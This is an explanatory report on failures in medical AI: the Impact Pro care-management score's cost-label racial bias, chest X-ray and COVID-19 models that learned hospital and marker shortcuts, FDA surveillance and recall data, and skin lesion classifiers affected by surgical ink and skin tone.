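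Black patients made up 17.7% of those above the 97th percentile. To measure the disparity, the team simulated replacing a White patient just above the cut-off with a sicker Black patient below it, and repeated this until the patients on either side were equally ill. This raised the Black share to 46.5%. No real score could be expected to achieve this, because the simulation used the illnesses patients turned out to have, which nobody knows in advance.

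### Why accuracy monitoring could not find the fault

Suppose a programme offers help to anyone with a predicted cost above $10,000, and the model predicts cost perfectly.

| Patient | Chronic conditions | Predicted cost | Actual cost | Offered help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | $12,000 | $12,000 | Yes |
| B | 4 | $7,000 | $7,000 | No |
| C | 2 | $7,000 | $7,000 | No |

A and B are equally ill, but B cannot take time off work to see specialists. The model predicts all three patients' costs exactly, so checking its predictions against actual costs will never reveal the problem with B's score. Finding it requires comparing B with C, who has the same score but half as many illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues made that comparison across thousands of patients.

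The accuracy checks on Impact Pro all had this limitation. Winkelman and Mehmud (2007), in *A Comparative Analysis of Claims-Based Tools for Health Risk Assessment*, compared commercial scores for the Society of Actuaries. One of their main measures was R-squared, the share of the variation in cost that a score explains:

R² = 1 − Σ(actual cost − predicted cost)² / Σ(actual cost − average cost)²

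Impact Pro scored 24.4%, the second highest of the eleven models tested as sold. Wickstrom later reported a rise from 22.9% to 26.0% between versions 5 and 6. The same slides gave the percentage of high-risk patients "correctly identified", meaning those who had gone on to cost a lot. A developer watching these figures would have concluded that the product was good and improving.

*Drift detection*, which tests for change over time in a model's inputs or outputs, was no more likely to help, because the spending gap was older than the software. Obermeyer and colleagues cite work on the gap from 1997.

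Black patients had 1.9 chronic conditions on average, compared with 1.2 for White patients, so their scores should have been higher than they were. A quick comparison by race could still have been reassuring, because Black patients' average score was slightly higher than White patients' (the 52nd percentile against the 50th), and they made up 17.7% of the top group but only 12% of the sample.

Doctors could not easily have caught the fault by reviewing the selected patients either. *Implementing a Hybrid Approach to Select Patients for Care Management* (2016) describes how Partners HealthCare, a Massachusetts hospital network, used Impact Pro's cost predictions in 2013 to help draw up lists of patients for doctors to review. The doctors judged 86% of the listed patients to be at high risk. This is weaker support for the score than it appears, because the lists did not include the patients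 it had passed over.

### Changing the label

Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models on the hospital's data, changing only the label, and tested them on patients held out of training. The table describes the 3% of patients each model scored highest.

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
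| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The model trained on illness selected a group that accounted for more of the illness and less of the spending, and the Black share of the group nearly doubled, to 26.7%. That figure is a better guide than the simulated 46.5% to what a new label could achieve.

The team then approached the developer, which repeated the analysis on its own national data from 3,695,943 commercially insured patients. It found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Together they tried a label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, without changing the inputs or training process. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758 conditions. This figure may somewhat overstate the improvement, since the new label included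 health and the researchers measured the improvement by a health outcome.

Singh and Ramamurthy (2019), in *Understanding racial bias in health using the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey data*, found the same bias in other models, which they trained on a national survey to predict high spending.

*Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error* (2023), which reanalysed a synthetic version of the hospital data, calls the chronic-condition measure of health "itself imperfect". It also found that cost misrepresented illness to a different degree among patients already enrolled in the programme than among those who were not. One likely reason is that closer supervision leads to more care and so more spending. If so, using the algorithm changes the cost data on which a developer would later retrain it.

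### Replies from the developer and a competitor

Optum told Nature that it appreciated the work but considered the conclusion "misleading", because the cost model was only one of the things hospitals were meant to use, along with "the doctor's expertise". In the hospital data, however, doctors corrected little of the disparity, if any. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Picking patients at random among those with the same scores would have given 18.3%, and the difference was not statistically significant. Picking the patients with the worst predicted health at each score would have given 26.9%.

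Government Technology's *NY Regulators Probe for Racial Bias in Health-Care Algorithm* quotes UnitedHealth's reply that the model was "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do". That is true, but it does not answer the criticism, because hospitals used the score to find patients who needed care. Optum had promoted it for that purpose too. Wickstrom's slides say it could be used to identify "members at greatest risk for future healthcare problems". On 25 October 2019, the day after the study came out, New York's regulators wrote to UnitedHealth, telling it to show that the algorithm was not discriminatory or stop using it.

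In Nature's report, Rayid Ghani, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, raised a different objection, arguing that audits should compare algorithms with human decisions. He said that in unpublished work on several public services, the algorithms had been biased but less so than people.

The consulting firm Milliman, which sells competing scores, tested two of its own models. Rode and Leida (2020), in *Testing Milliman Advanced Risk Adjuster models for racial bias*, found no meaningful gap between Black and White patients, even though these models also predict cost. Among Medicare patients in the top 3% of scores on one model, White patients had 21.7 chronic conditions on average and Black patients had 21.5. The firm thought this might be because its models ignore past spending and make little use of information on procedures.

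That explanation is plausible. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023) reanalysed the data that Obermeyer and colleagues released and found that when a developer has only a proxy label, leaving out some inputs can make a score more accurate and fairer. This finding qualifies the claim in Obermeyer's later *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, quoted in *Patient-Centered Appraisal of Race-Free Clinical Risk Assessment* (2021), that a biased target produces a biased algorithm whatever the inputs. A better choice of inputs may reduce the bias without removing it.

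But Milliman's test was weaker than the original because Rode and Leida had no laboratory results and counted illnesses from insurance claims, the same kind of record that produced the scores. They acknowledged that this would miss conditions nobody had recorded. If patient B in the example never sees a doctor, B's illnesses are missing from both the score and the check, so B looks healthy in both. A second outcome is most useful when it comes from a source that does not share the suspected fault.

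### How long it took

No source gives the date the hospital in the study began using the score. Wickstrom dates Impact Pro's first release to 2001, and ThinkAdvisor's *Louisiana Blue to Use Predictive Modeling Software* (2002) reports that a Louisiana insurer had agreed to use it to choose members for preventive care and care management. The first part of the detection lag, from release to the first recorded sign, was therefore up to 18 years. It may have been shorter, because the product went through several versions and the sources do not describe the first one's label. Counted from the earliest patients in the study, it was about six years.

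The second part, from sign to cause, was short by comparison because the paper that reported the disparity also explained it. The end of the third part is unknown because it is unclear whether the new label reached customers. In 2019 Obermeyer and colleagues were working unpaid with the developer and hoped to include better labels in a future version. Optum's 2024 product sheet, *Analyze future risk and health care usage*, describes the scoring engine behind Impact Pro as predicting future cost and the chances of a hospital admission or an avoidable emergency visit. It does not mention a model trained on chronic illness.

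### Care-management scores in 2025 and 2026

Developers still sell cost predictions for this purpose. Milliman's *Unlock superior population health insights* (2026) reports that the company's latest models explain 37% of the variation in the next year's spending for commercially insured patients and 32% for Medicare patients. It recommends using the highest scores to guide referrals to care management. Milliman also checks the scores against later hospital admissions and emergency visits. This is better than checking them against cost alone, but those outcomes also depend partly on who seeks care, and Milliman reports no results by race.

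California has tried a different approach for Medi-Cal, its public insurance for people on low incomes. California DHCS's *Risk Stratification, Segmentation, and Tiering Transparency Document* (2026) describes thirteen models, none of which predicts spending. Some predict harmful events such as a health crisis, some predict social risk, and others predict that a patient will *not* use recommended care. DHCS, the state's health department, added the last type of model because people who use few services can look low-risk when they have unmet needs. It also compared the models' performance across groups defined by race, language, age and sex. As of April 2026, the department had not decided whether to formally adopt the system.

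Researchers have also looked for ways to detect a bad label with less data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, published in 2025, tested a method called AEquity on the choice between cost and illness, using only 1,024 patients. The method helps a developer choose between candidate labels, but someone still has to collect a measure of health to include among them.

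### Does a bad target count as goal misgeneralization?

Strictly speaking, this is not a case of a model learning the wrong goal. The developers trained the model to predict cost, and it still did that well in use, which is how Langosco and colleagues tell a bad target from a misgeneralized goal. The repair also differs, because more varied training examples can correct a misgeneralized goal but would only have made this model better at predicting cost. The *Playbook*'s term, "label choice bias", describes the fault more exactly.

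The two are still worth studying together because both leave users with a model that performs the wrong task competently, and the same kind of test exposes both. Comparing patients with equal scores but unequal illness exposed the problem in this algorithm, as the permeable wall did in the CoinRun agent.

A bad target is harder to detect in one respect, because the training measure does not reveal it. Someone has to check the model against an outcome that its developers did not train it to predict.

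## Chest X-ray models that recognised the hospital instead of the disease

In 2017 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) published a large collection of chest X-rays, with labels that software had extracted from radiologists' reports. Researchers soon trained neural networks on it, and the makers of one, CheXNet, announced that it detected pneumonia as well as radiologists did. Unlike the cost score, these models were trained on a label close to the intended goal, but they relied on shortcuts.

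The three studies that exposed this problem all examined research models. Nobody sold these models or is known to have used them to treat patients. A related model for COVID-19 did reach some hospitals, but it is unclear what they used it for.

### Pneumonia at two hospitals

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues tested whether a model like CheXNet would work in hospitals that had not supplied its training data. They gathered 158,323 X-rays: 112,120 from the NIH's hospital, 42,396 from Mount Sinai in New York and 3,807 from a network in Indiana. They trained one model on NIH images, one on Mount Sinai images and one on both, and used the Indiana images only for testing. The table gives each model's AUROC on images that were not used to train it.

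| Trained on | NIH test | Mount Sinai test | NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | Indiana test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

Within each hospital, the model trained on both hospitals did no better than the model trained on that hospital alone, although it scored far higher than the others in the pooled column. In Indiana it scored 0.815.

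Radiologists' reports indicated pneumonia in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images but only 1.2% of the NIH images. Most of the Mount Sinai images came from portable machines, which staff use for inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department. The team's labelling software also labelled Mount Sinai images as showing pneumonia when the radiologist had mentioned it only as a possibility. A model that could tell the hospitals apart could therefore do well by giving every Mount Sinai patient a high pneumonia score.

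Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to identify which hospital an X-ray came from, and it was right for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images and 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture to mark left or right. Covering the token would not have solved the problem, because when the team divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

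### How a model can score well by knowing only the hospital

Suppose 40 of the 100 X-rays taken at hospital A come from patients with pneumonia, compared with 10 of the 550 taken at hospital B. A model ignores the lungs and scores every patient by their hospital's pneumonia rate, which is 0.40 at A and about 0.02 at B.

With 50 ill patients and 600 healthy ones, the AUROC depends on 30,000 pairs:

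- In 21,600 pairs (72%), the ill patient is from A and the healthy one from B. The model ranks them correctly.
- In 600 pairs (2%), the ill patient is from B and the healthy one from A. The model ranks them wrongly.
- In 7,800 pairs (26%), both patients are from the same hospital and have the same score. A tie counts as half.

The pooled AUROC is 0.72 + 0.26/2 = 0.85. Within either hospital every pair is a tie, so the AUROC is 0.5. For any two hospitals where A has the higher rate, the pooled result for such a model is

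AUROC = 0.5 + (share of all ill patients who are at A − share of all healthy patients who are at A) / 2

In the example, this is 0.5 + (0.8 − 0.1)/2, or 0.85. In the real test set, about 92% of the pneumonia cases and 20% of the other images came from Mount Sinai, which gives about 0.86. Zech and colleagues calculated the exact figure, 0.861, after outside reviewers had read their analysis. A model that based its predictions only on the hospital would have scored higher than their NIH model on the pooled test and the same as their Mount Sinai model.

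In about 73% of the pairs in the pooled test data, the ill patient came from Mount Sinai and the healthy one from NIH. The joint model scored only 0.805 and 0.733 within the individual hospitals, so to reach 0.931 overall it must have ranked at least about 98% of these cross-hospital pairs correctly. Sicker patients at Mount Sinai might explain some of the difference between its performance on these pairs and within each hospital, but are unlikely to explain such a large one.

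To test this explanation, the team drew new training sets of 10,000 patients from each hospital. They kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5% and changed only how the cases were divided between the hospitals. When both hospitals had a rate of 5%, the model scored 0.739 on pooled images and 0.732 in Indiana. When Mount Sinai had 9.9% and the NIH 0.1%, it scored 0.899 on pooled images and 0.641 in Indiana. Reversing the imbalance gave 0.849 and 0.683. The rise in the pooled score is solid evidence that the model used the hospital to predict pneumonia. The fall in Indiana is less certain, because only 39 of the Indiana images showed pneumonia.

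This is the kind of shortcut that, as D'Amour and colleagues point out, retraining on the same data does not remove.

A model trained and tested at a single hospital can also learn to recognise where an X-ray was taken instead of the disease. A network could tell Mount Sinai's inpatient X-rays from its emergency department's without error, and pneumonia was more common among the inpatients (41.1% compared with 32.8%). The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the hospital's archive stored one set with black and white reversed. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images by hand.

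A simple check is to test how well the label can be predicted without the image. *Comparative Evaluation of EfficientNet-B3, Vision Transformers, and RETFound* describes this check on a research collection of retina photographs. The images of diabetic eye disease came from one source, and those of six other categories came from others. A rule based only on file width, which labelled an image "diabetic" if it was 1,024 pixels wide, was correct for 11,221 of 11,223 images.

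### COVID-19 and the letters on the film

Early in the pandemic, researchers trained many COVID-19 detectors on positive X-rays from one source and negative ones from another, so any difference between the sources matched the label perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee rebuilt such models to find out what they had learned (*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, 2020; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2021).

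DeGrave and colleagues made two datasets. The first imitated common practice. It combined 408 images from scientific papers and websites, most of them of COVID-19, with 112,120 NIH images as negatives. The second was meant to be fairer, with 1,596 positive and 96,270 negative images from the same region of Spain. The model trained on each dataset had an AUROC above 0.99 on held-out images from that dataset, but the AUROCs fell to 0.76 and 0.70 when each model was tested on the other dataset. The models had lost about half or more of their advantage over guessing, which scores 0.5, and drawing positives and negatives from one region did not prevent this.

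A drop like this can have other causes. Simpler models showed the same drop, so the size of the network did not cause it. The positive images in the first dataset might also have shown more obvious disease, since people had picked them for publication, but the drop persisted when the team counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 in it.

The team then made *saliency maps*, which colour each pixel by its influence on the model's output. To measure that influence, they gradually blended a comparison image into the patient's X-ray and added up each pixel's effect on the output along the way. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the letters that mark left and right, arrows that authors had drawn on published figures, the corners of the image and the diaphragm.

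A saliency map can only suggest a cause, so DeGrave and colleagues edited the images. In one pair, they swapped the left-right markers between a COVID-positive and a COVID-negative X-ray. The model's estimate for the negative patient rose from about one in a million to about 50%. Out of 1,000 swaps of random patches of the same size, only about four raised the estimate more. For the positive patient, the swap cut the odds by a factor of nearly 300, but the original estimate was so high that it stayed near 99%. Moving a negative patient's shoulders to the top of the frame, where they tended to appear in positive images, raised another estimate from about one in 76,000 to just under 1%. These figures describe single images, but they show that the output changed with features unrelated to the disease.

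External validation can still miss a shortcut that works in more than one place. In the Spanish dataset, 58% of the positive images were taken with the beam entering from the front, compared with 5% of the negative ones. Networks could recognise the beam's direction and the patient's sex about as well at new hospitals as at the old one. If hospitals elsewhere also X-ray COVID-19 patients from the front, a model that relies on the beam's direction will pass external validation. DeGrave and colleagues concluded that genuine signs of disease accounted for only a minority of their models' performance, though they did not measure the exact share.

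DeGrave told the Allen School (2021), the computer science school at the University of Washington, that clinical use of such models was probably "rare or nonexistent", because hospitals had a laboratory test and feared liability. However, several hospitals had installed one of the models, COVID-Net, though it was unclear whether they used it for patients or only for research.

### A collapsed lung that someone had already treated

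A pneumothorax is a collapsed lung, caused by air trapped between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors treat it by inserting a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out. The condition can be fatal if untreated but is usually harmless once treated, so a detector is most useful for patients who do not yet have a drain.

*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a copy of CheXNet that Zech had made public. Oakden-Rayner, a radiologist, looked through the model's mistakes and noticed that many of the cases it had missed had no chest drain. Oakden-Rayner then recorded whether each pneumothorax in the test images had a drain, and the team recalculated the results.

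| Pneumothorax cases | AUROC | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|
| With a chest drain (80% of cases) | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Without a chest drain (20%) | 0.77 | 0.60 |

The overall AUROC of 0.87 was in line with published results and did not reveal the difference. As with the sepsis model, the inputs contained evidence of what a doctor had already concluded.

These figures alone do not prove that the model relied on drains, because the cases with drains were also more numerous and had more accurate labels, which would help any model. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) provides stronger evidence. Earlier studies had found that pneumothorax detectors worked better for one sex than for the other, and the share of patients with drains also differed by sex. *Slicing Through Bias* balanced the data so that drains were equally common in both sexes, and the difference in AUROC between them was no longer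 statistically significant. The paper attributed much of the original gap to the drains.

A test at another hospital would probably not have caught this fault, because hospitals everywhere treat a pneumothorax with a drain. Zech and colleagues had warned a year earlier that such a model might perform well across hospitals and still miss new cases in an emergency department. Checking results within each hospital would not have helped either. To find the fault, somebody had to divide the patients by whether they had been treated, and the original labels did not include that information.

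Reading through errors depends on the reader noticing a pattern, so Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also tried an automatic method. They grouped the pneumothorax images by the features the network had computed from them, then compared the groups' error rates. Drains appeared in 84% of images in the low-error group and 17% of those in the high-error group, so a person comparing the two would have had a good chance of spotting the cause. The method did not separate the known subgroups in a set of limb X-rays.

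Newer models can have a similar problem. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that models that handle both images and text can fail on particular findings despite good average accuracy.

None of the research models had a release date, so *detection lag* does not strictly apply. Zech and colleagues exposed the weakness in CheXNet's approach about a year after CheXNet was published, and DeGrave and colleagues posted their results about seven months after COVID-Net appeared in March 2020. Public images and code made this possible by letting anyone who doubted a result rebuild the model and test it.

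### What is known about products on the market

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, had authorised more than 1,600 devices that use AI by December 2026. Most are for radiology. Nearly all reach the market through a route called 510(k), in which the manufacturer shows that a device is equivalent to one already on sale and does not have to test it prospectively on people.

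There is little evidence on how these products perform in use. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched trial registries and the medical literature for every device cleared by 5 December 2025. Only 34 of the 1,357 were linked to a registered prospective trial, and only three had studies of outcomes such as deaths or readmissions. For older devices, the tests before release are also hard to judge. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found that most of the FDA's public summaries of devices cleared up to July 2023 did not describe the design of the supporting study. A buyer reading such a summary could not tell whether a high AUROC came from pooling hospitals with different rates of disease.

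Marketed products do not necessarily share the research models' faults, and some developers check for them. *Analysis of Line and Tube Detection Performance* (Tang, Seah and colleagues, 2023) looked for hidden subgroups of images with lines and tubes on which a chest X-ray model from the Sydney company Annalise.ai performed poorly. But without studies of products in use, regulators depend mainly on reports of problems.

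### Why a wrong diagnosis seldom becomes a report

American manufacturers must tell the FDA when a device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, or has malfunctioned in a way that would likely cause one if it happened again. Hospitals and importers have reporting duties too. The reports go into a public database called MAUDE.

Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, linked 823 AI devices to 943 reports filed between 2010 and 2023. A machine that identifies microbes and a blood glucose meter sold to consumers accounted for 594 of the reports. The paper's text attributes more than 98% of reports to fewer than five devices, but its own table attributes 82% to the four largest product categories. None of the reports gave the location of the event, 32% had no date, and 73% did not record whether the reporter was a health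 professional, compared with 43% for medical devices in general.

About 91% of the reports described malfunctions. The reporting form suits a device that breaks, such as a monitor that fails to send an alarm, but it suits a device that makes predictions much less well. Babic and colleagues give the example of a device that puts a patient's chance of a disease at 80%. If the patient is healthy, the device may still be working properly, because one in five such patients should be healthy. But if it gives 80% to each of 100 patients and only 30 have the disease, something is wrong. The reporting system collects events one patient at a time, so nobody can see this problem from a single report.

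The same applies to the pneumothorax detector. A doctor who finds a collapsed lung that the software missed has seen one error, and everyone expects the software to make some. The pattern becomes visible only when someone compares the cases it missed with the cases it caught. A doctor who stops trusting the software may simply ignore it, which also produces no report.

Wrong diagnoses sometimes reach the database, usually because the patient came to harm soon afterwards. In January 2019 a patient had a normal result from HeartFlow, a service that analyses heart scans, then developed serious chest pain. A further scan showed that the result had been wrong, and the hospital sent the patient for an urgent procedure. HeartFlow traced the error to one of its human analysts, not the software. In both of the reports classified as deaths, relatives of glucose meter users had told the company of a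 death, but neither report linked it to the device. The number of reports is therefore a poor measure of how safe an AI device is, because it can understate or overstate the harm. It also can't be used to calculate a rate, because the database does not record how often people used each device.

### What recalls show

Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) found in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* that 60 of 950 AI devices had accounted for 182 recalls by November 2024. Manufacturers attributed 109 of these to diagnostic or measurement errors, so companies do discover and act on wrong outputs. However, that category is too broad to show whether any model had relied on a shortcut. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the share for 510(k) devices in general. The federal health department told Healthcare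 Brew (2025), a news site, that it could not confirm the study's numbers.

In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found that 43 of 903 devices had been recalled, a median of 458 days after authorisation. This median is the nearest available figure to a typical detection lag for marketed medical AI, but it covers all kinds of problem and only devices whose problems somebody found, so a device with an undetected shortcut would be counted as having no problem. Products that combined software with hardware had a recall rate of 12.1%, compared with 2.1% for software alone. Software may be safer, or its faults may be harder to notice than hardware faults.

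Both teams found more recalls among devices without clinical testing. In Ren and colleagues' data, manufacturers recalled 7.8% of devices without a clinical performance study, compared with 2.6% of those with one. The link weakened when the team adjusted for other differences between devices, so it is suggestive at best.

### US rules on monitoring

The reporting duty applies to all medical devices, whether or not they contain AI. The FDA can attach extra conditions to particular products, but it has no general rule requiring manufacturers to keep measuring an AI device's accuracy after selling it. TechTarget describes the AI guidance that the agency finalised at the end of 2024 as non-binding, and in January 2025 the FDA issued further draft guidance on the evidence that makers of AI devices should supply.

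On 30 September 2025 the FDA asked the public how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use. Its *Request For Public Comment* (2025) acknowledges that developers test many devices mainly on past data or fixed benchmarks, which are not designed to predict behaviour in changing conditions. The FDA asked hospitals and companies which measures they use, where they get their data, how they divide the work between experts and automatic checks, and what prompts them to investigate further. Comments closed on 1 December 2025. The FDA stated in the request that it was not proposing a change in policy.

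Monitoring for drift would help if a hospital bought new scanners, though not always. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) notes that subtle differences in how a hospital takes its images can reduce a model's performance without setting off alarms based on distance from the training data. Monitoring would also miss a detector that has relied on chest drains since its first day, because its behaviour has not drifted. To find that fault, a hospital would need confirmed diagnoses and a record of which patients had already been treated.

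The FDA continued to consult in August 2026, when it published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI (FDA, 2026). The paper's topics included monitoring after sale, and it drew more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. In October the FDA listed AI among its guidance priorities for the 2027 fiscal year, according to Taylor's (2026) *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*. The most concrete step came in December, when Yesil's (2026) *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure* reported that the agency had hired ECRI, a patient-safety organisation, to develop a surveillance system for AI devices. Until then, regulators had no central way to track how the devices performed in hospitals.

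## Skin lesion models affected by ink marks and skin tone

Researchers found the X-ray shortcuts in research software, but they have also found shortcuts in skin cancer classifiers already on sale. These classifiers estimate from a photograph whether a mole or other lesion is malignant. Some use ordinary photographs, and others use *dermoscopic* images, which staff take through a magnifying lens that shows deeper layers of the skin.

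### The same moles with and without ink

Doctors often mark a suspicious lesion with a violet surgical pen before removing it. In *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, Winkler and colleagues (2019) tested how this ink affected a neural network approved for sale in Europe as a medical device. The network was trained on more than 120,000 dermoscopic images with their diagnoses.

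Between August and November 2018, the team photographed 130 lesions, of which 23 were melanomas (a dangerous form of skin cancer) and 107 were harmless moles. They photographed each lesion without ink and then with it, and cropped the inked pictures to remove the marks. The counts below are calculated from the percentages they published.

| Photographs | Melanomas flagged (of 23) | Moles wrongly flagged (of 107) | AUROC |
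|---|---|---|---|
| Without ink | 22 | 17 | 0.969 |
| With ink | 23 | 58 | 0.922 |
| Inked, then cropped | 23 | 3 | 0.993 |

The ink more than tripled the false alarms. The model flagged 39 lesions without the ink, of which 22 were melanomas, and 81 with it, of which 23 were melanomas. Sensitivity rose from 95.7% to 100%, but the difference is one melanoma and could be chance. Both tests used the same lesions, so differences between patients cannot explain the result. Saliency maps also pointed to the ink.

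The AUROC fell much less than the false alarms rose. It compares the scores of inked melanomas with those of inked moles, so if the ink raises both, much of the effect cancels out. But the raised scores push more moles over a fixed alarm threshold. In a clinic where only some lesions are inked, the AUROC could fall further, because an inked mole might score above an unmarked melanoma.

Winkler and colleagues suggested that ink had been more common on the melanomas in the training images than on the moles. If so, the ink was a sign of a doctor's suspicion, as antibiotic orders were for the sepsis model. Ink may not have been the only distraction, since the network raised fewer false alarms on the cropped pictures than on the clean ones. The network may have been misled by something else in the surrounding skin, or it may have done better with a closer view.

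The team advised doctors to keep ink out of pictures meant for a classifier. That protects patients from unnecessary biopsies, but it leaves the shortcut in the model.

### Skin tone, unfamiliar diseases and doubtful labels

Researchers can test the effect of ink by photographing a lesion before and after marking it. To test the effect of skin tone, they have to compare different patients, who may also differ in their diseases and in how reliable their diagnoses are.

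In *Disparities in Dermatology AI*, Daneshjou, Vodrahalli and colleagues (2021) assembled Diverse Dermatology Images (DDI), a test set of 656 photographs from a range of skin tones, with diagnoses confirmed by laboratory analysis of tissue. When they ran leading research classifiers on it, AUROCs fell by 29% to 40% from the originally reported values. A classifier that had scored 0.90 would drop to between 0.54 and 0.64. Both dark skin and uncommon diseases contributed to the drop. The work appeared in *Science Advances* in 2022.

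Doubtful labels are a third possible cause. DeGrave, Cai and colleagues report in *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration* that laboratories had confirmed about 65% of the 20,260 diagnoses they took from a widely used archive. Most of the others rested on repeated imaging, expert opinion or unspecified means. Errors in the classifiers' training labels could explain much of the fall, though errors in DDI's labels are unlikely to, because every diagnosis in DDI is based on tissue. DDI may also be a harder test because doctors usually take tissue only from lesions that worry them, so it probably contains few of the obviously harmless moles that make other tests easier.

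Kunwor, Poudel and colleagues (2026), in *Disease Burden over Skin Tone*, tried to separate the effects of disease and skin tone, again using research models. They fitted a simple classifier to the features of a network trained on skin cancer images, without changing the network itself. Balanced accuracy (the average of each category's accuracy) was 0.62 on familiar kinds of lesion and 0.21 on a collection mostly of rashes, infections and other conditions missing from the network's training. Guessing among the seven categories would give about 0.14.

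A cancer-trained network might do badly on unfamiliar skin conditions only because it was never trained on their labels. To check, the team used the network's features to find each image's ten nearest neighbours and counted how many shared its diagnosis. For cancer images, the share was 42 percentage points above chance. For the unfamiliar conditions, it was only 6 points above chance, compared with 23 for a model trained on a broad range of skin diseases. The cancer network had therefore learned little that helps tell the new conditions apart.

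The effect of skin tone looked smaller, but the disease and skin-tone tests used different tasks, so their results are not on the same scale. On DDI, the cancer network's accuracy differed by 0.14 between the best and worst of three skin-tone groups, and it was lowest for the lightest group. Each group had only 55 to 77 test images, so some gap would appear by chance alone, and a real disadvantage for darker skin could easily have gone unnoticed. *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis*, which pools results from many studies, puts that disadvantage at 0.07 in AUROC.

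The evidence that models struggle with unfamiliar diseases is stronger. According to *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point*, the best entry in a 2019 international competition had a balanced accuracy of 82.0% on a familiar benchmark and 58.8% on images chosen to resemble clinical practice. Diagnoses missing from the training data were particularly difficult.

Much of this is loss of skill under distribution shift, not pursuit of a wrong goal. The remedy is to broaden the training data. Daneshjou and colleagues found that training methods designed to make models more robust did not remove the bias without diverse images. *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point* reports that further training on suitable images narrowed the gap. A classifier that treated dark skin itself as a sign of cancer would have a different fault, which evaluators could not detect from accuracy figures alone.

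### Auditing classifiers with altered images

DeGrave and colleagues generated *counterfactual images*, versions of a photograph changed just enough to flip a classifier's prediction, to find out which features drive its predictions. The journal version of their audit is *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI* (2023). Saliency maps, which DeGrave had used on the COVID-19 models, show which parts of an image affect a classifier's prediction, but not which features of those parts matter. This is a serious limitation for skin lesions, because colour, texture and pattern overlap in the same pixels.

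The audit covered five classifiers. Two were smartphone apps available to the public, Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection. The third was a 2018 academic version of ModelDerm. Allen School's *More than skin deep* (2024) notes that ModelDerm later received approval for use in Europe, but the team could not obtain the approved version. The fourth, DeepDerm, was a reproduction of a famous academic classifier, and the fifth was an imitation of the winning entry in a 2020 competition.

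For each classifier, the team trained an image generator to alter a photograph realistically into two versions, one that the classifier labelled benign and one that it labelled malignant. The training penalised changes that did not affect the classifier's output, so differences between the two versions were likely to affect it.

Two dermatologists then examined thousands of these images without knowing which verdict each had received. For each pair, they chose the image that looked more like melanoma, then described the differences in their own words. The team counted the descriptions to find which features usually accompanied a malignant verdict.

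| Feature | Usual effect on the verdict | Do dermatologists use it? |
|---|---|---|
| Darker lesion | Toward malignant, with one exception | Yes |
| Irregular network of pigment | Toward malignant in three classifiers | Yes |
| More colours in the lesion | Toward malignant | Yes |
| Brown spots on surrounding skin | Differed between classifiers | Not in diagnostic guidelines, though they can indicate sun exposure |
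| Hair on surrounding skin | Toward benign in dermoscopic images, sometimes toward malignant in ordinary ones | No |
| Pink tint | Differed between classifiers | No |
| Darker surrounding skin | Toward malignant in ordinary photographs | No |

All five classifiers had therefore learned something medically sensible. The exception in the first row was ModelDerm, which treated darker lesions as more benign in dermoscopic images. Its developers had trained it only on ordinary photographs, so dermoscopic images were a new kind of input.

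The generated pictures could have misled the dermatologists, so the team also changed one feature directly. They shifted the colour of all 20,260 real dermoscopic images and recorded each classifier's output. When the images were made pinker, Scanoma classified more of them as malignant and DeepDerm classified more as benign, as the counterfactuals had suggested. A different camera or lamp could cause the same colour shift. HealthITAnalytics quotes Daneshjou, who also worked on the audit, suggesting that one classifier's training set may have happened to include many melanomas on hairy skin, which could explain how hair became a cue.

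The darker surrounding skin is harder to interpret because the audit could not distinguish a darker complexion from dimmer lighting in the generated images. Either would be a concern, since many cameras reproduce dark skin less accurately. The darkening appeared most often in counterfactuals for the competition-style classifier, whose training images showed only light skin.

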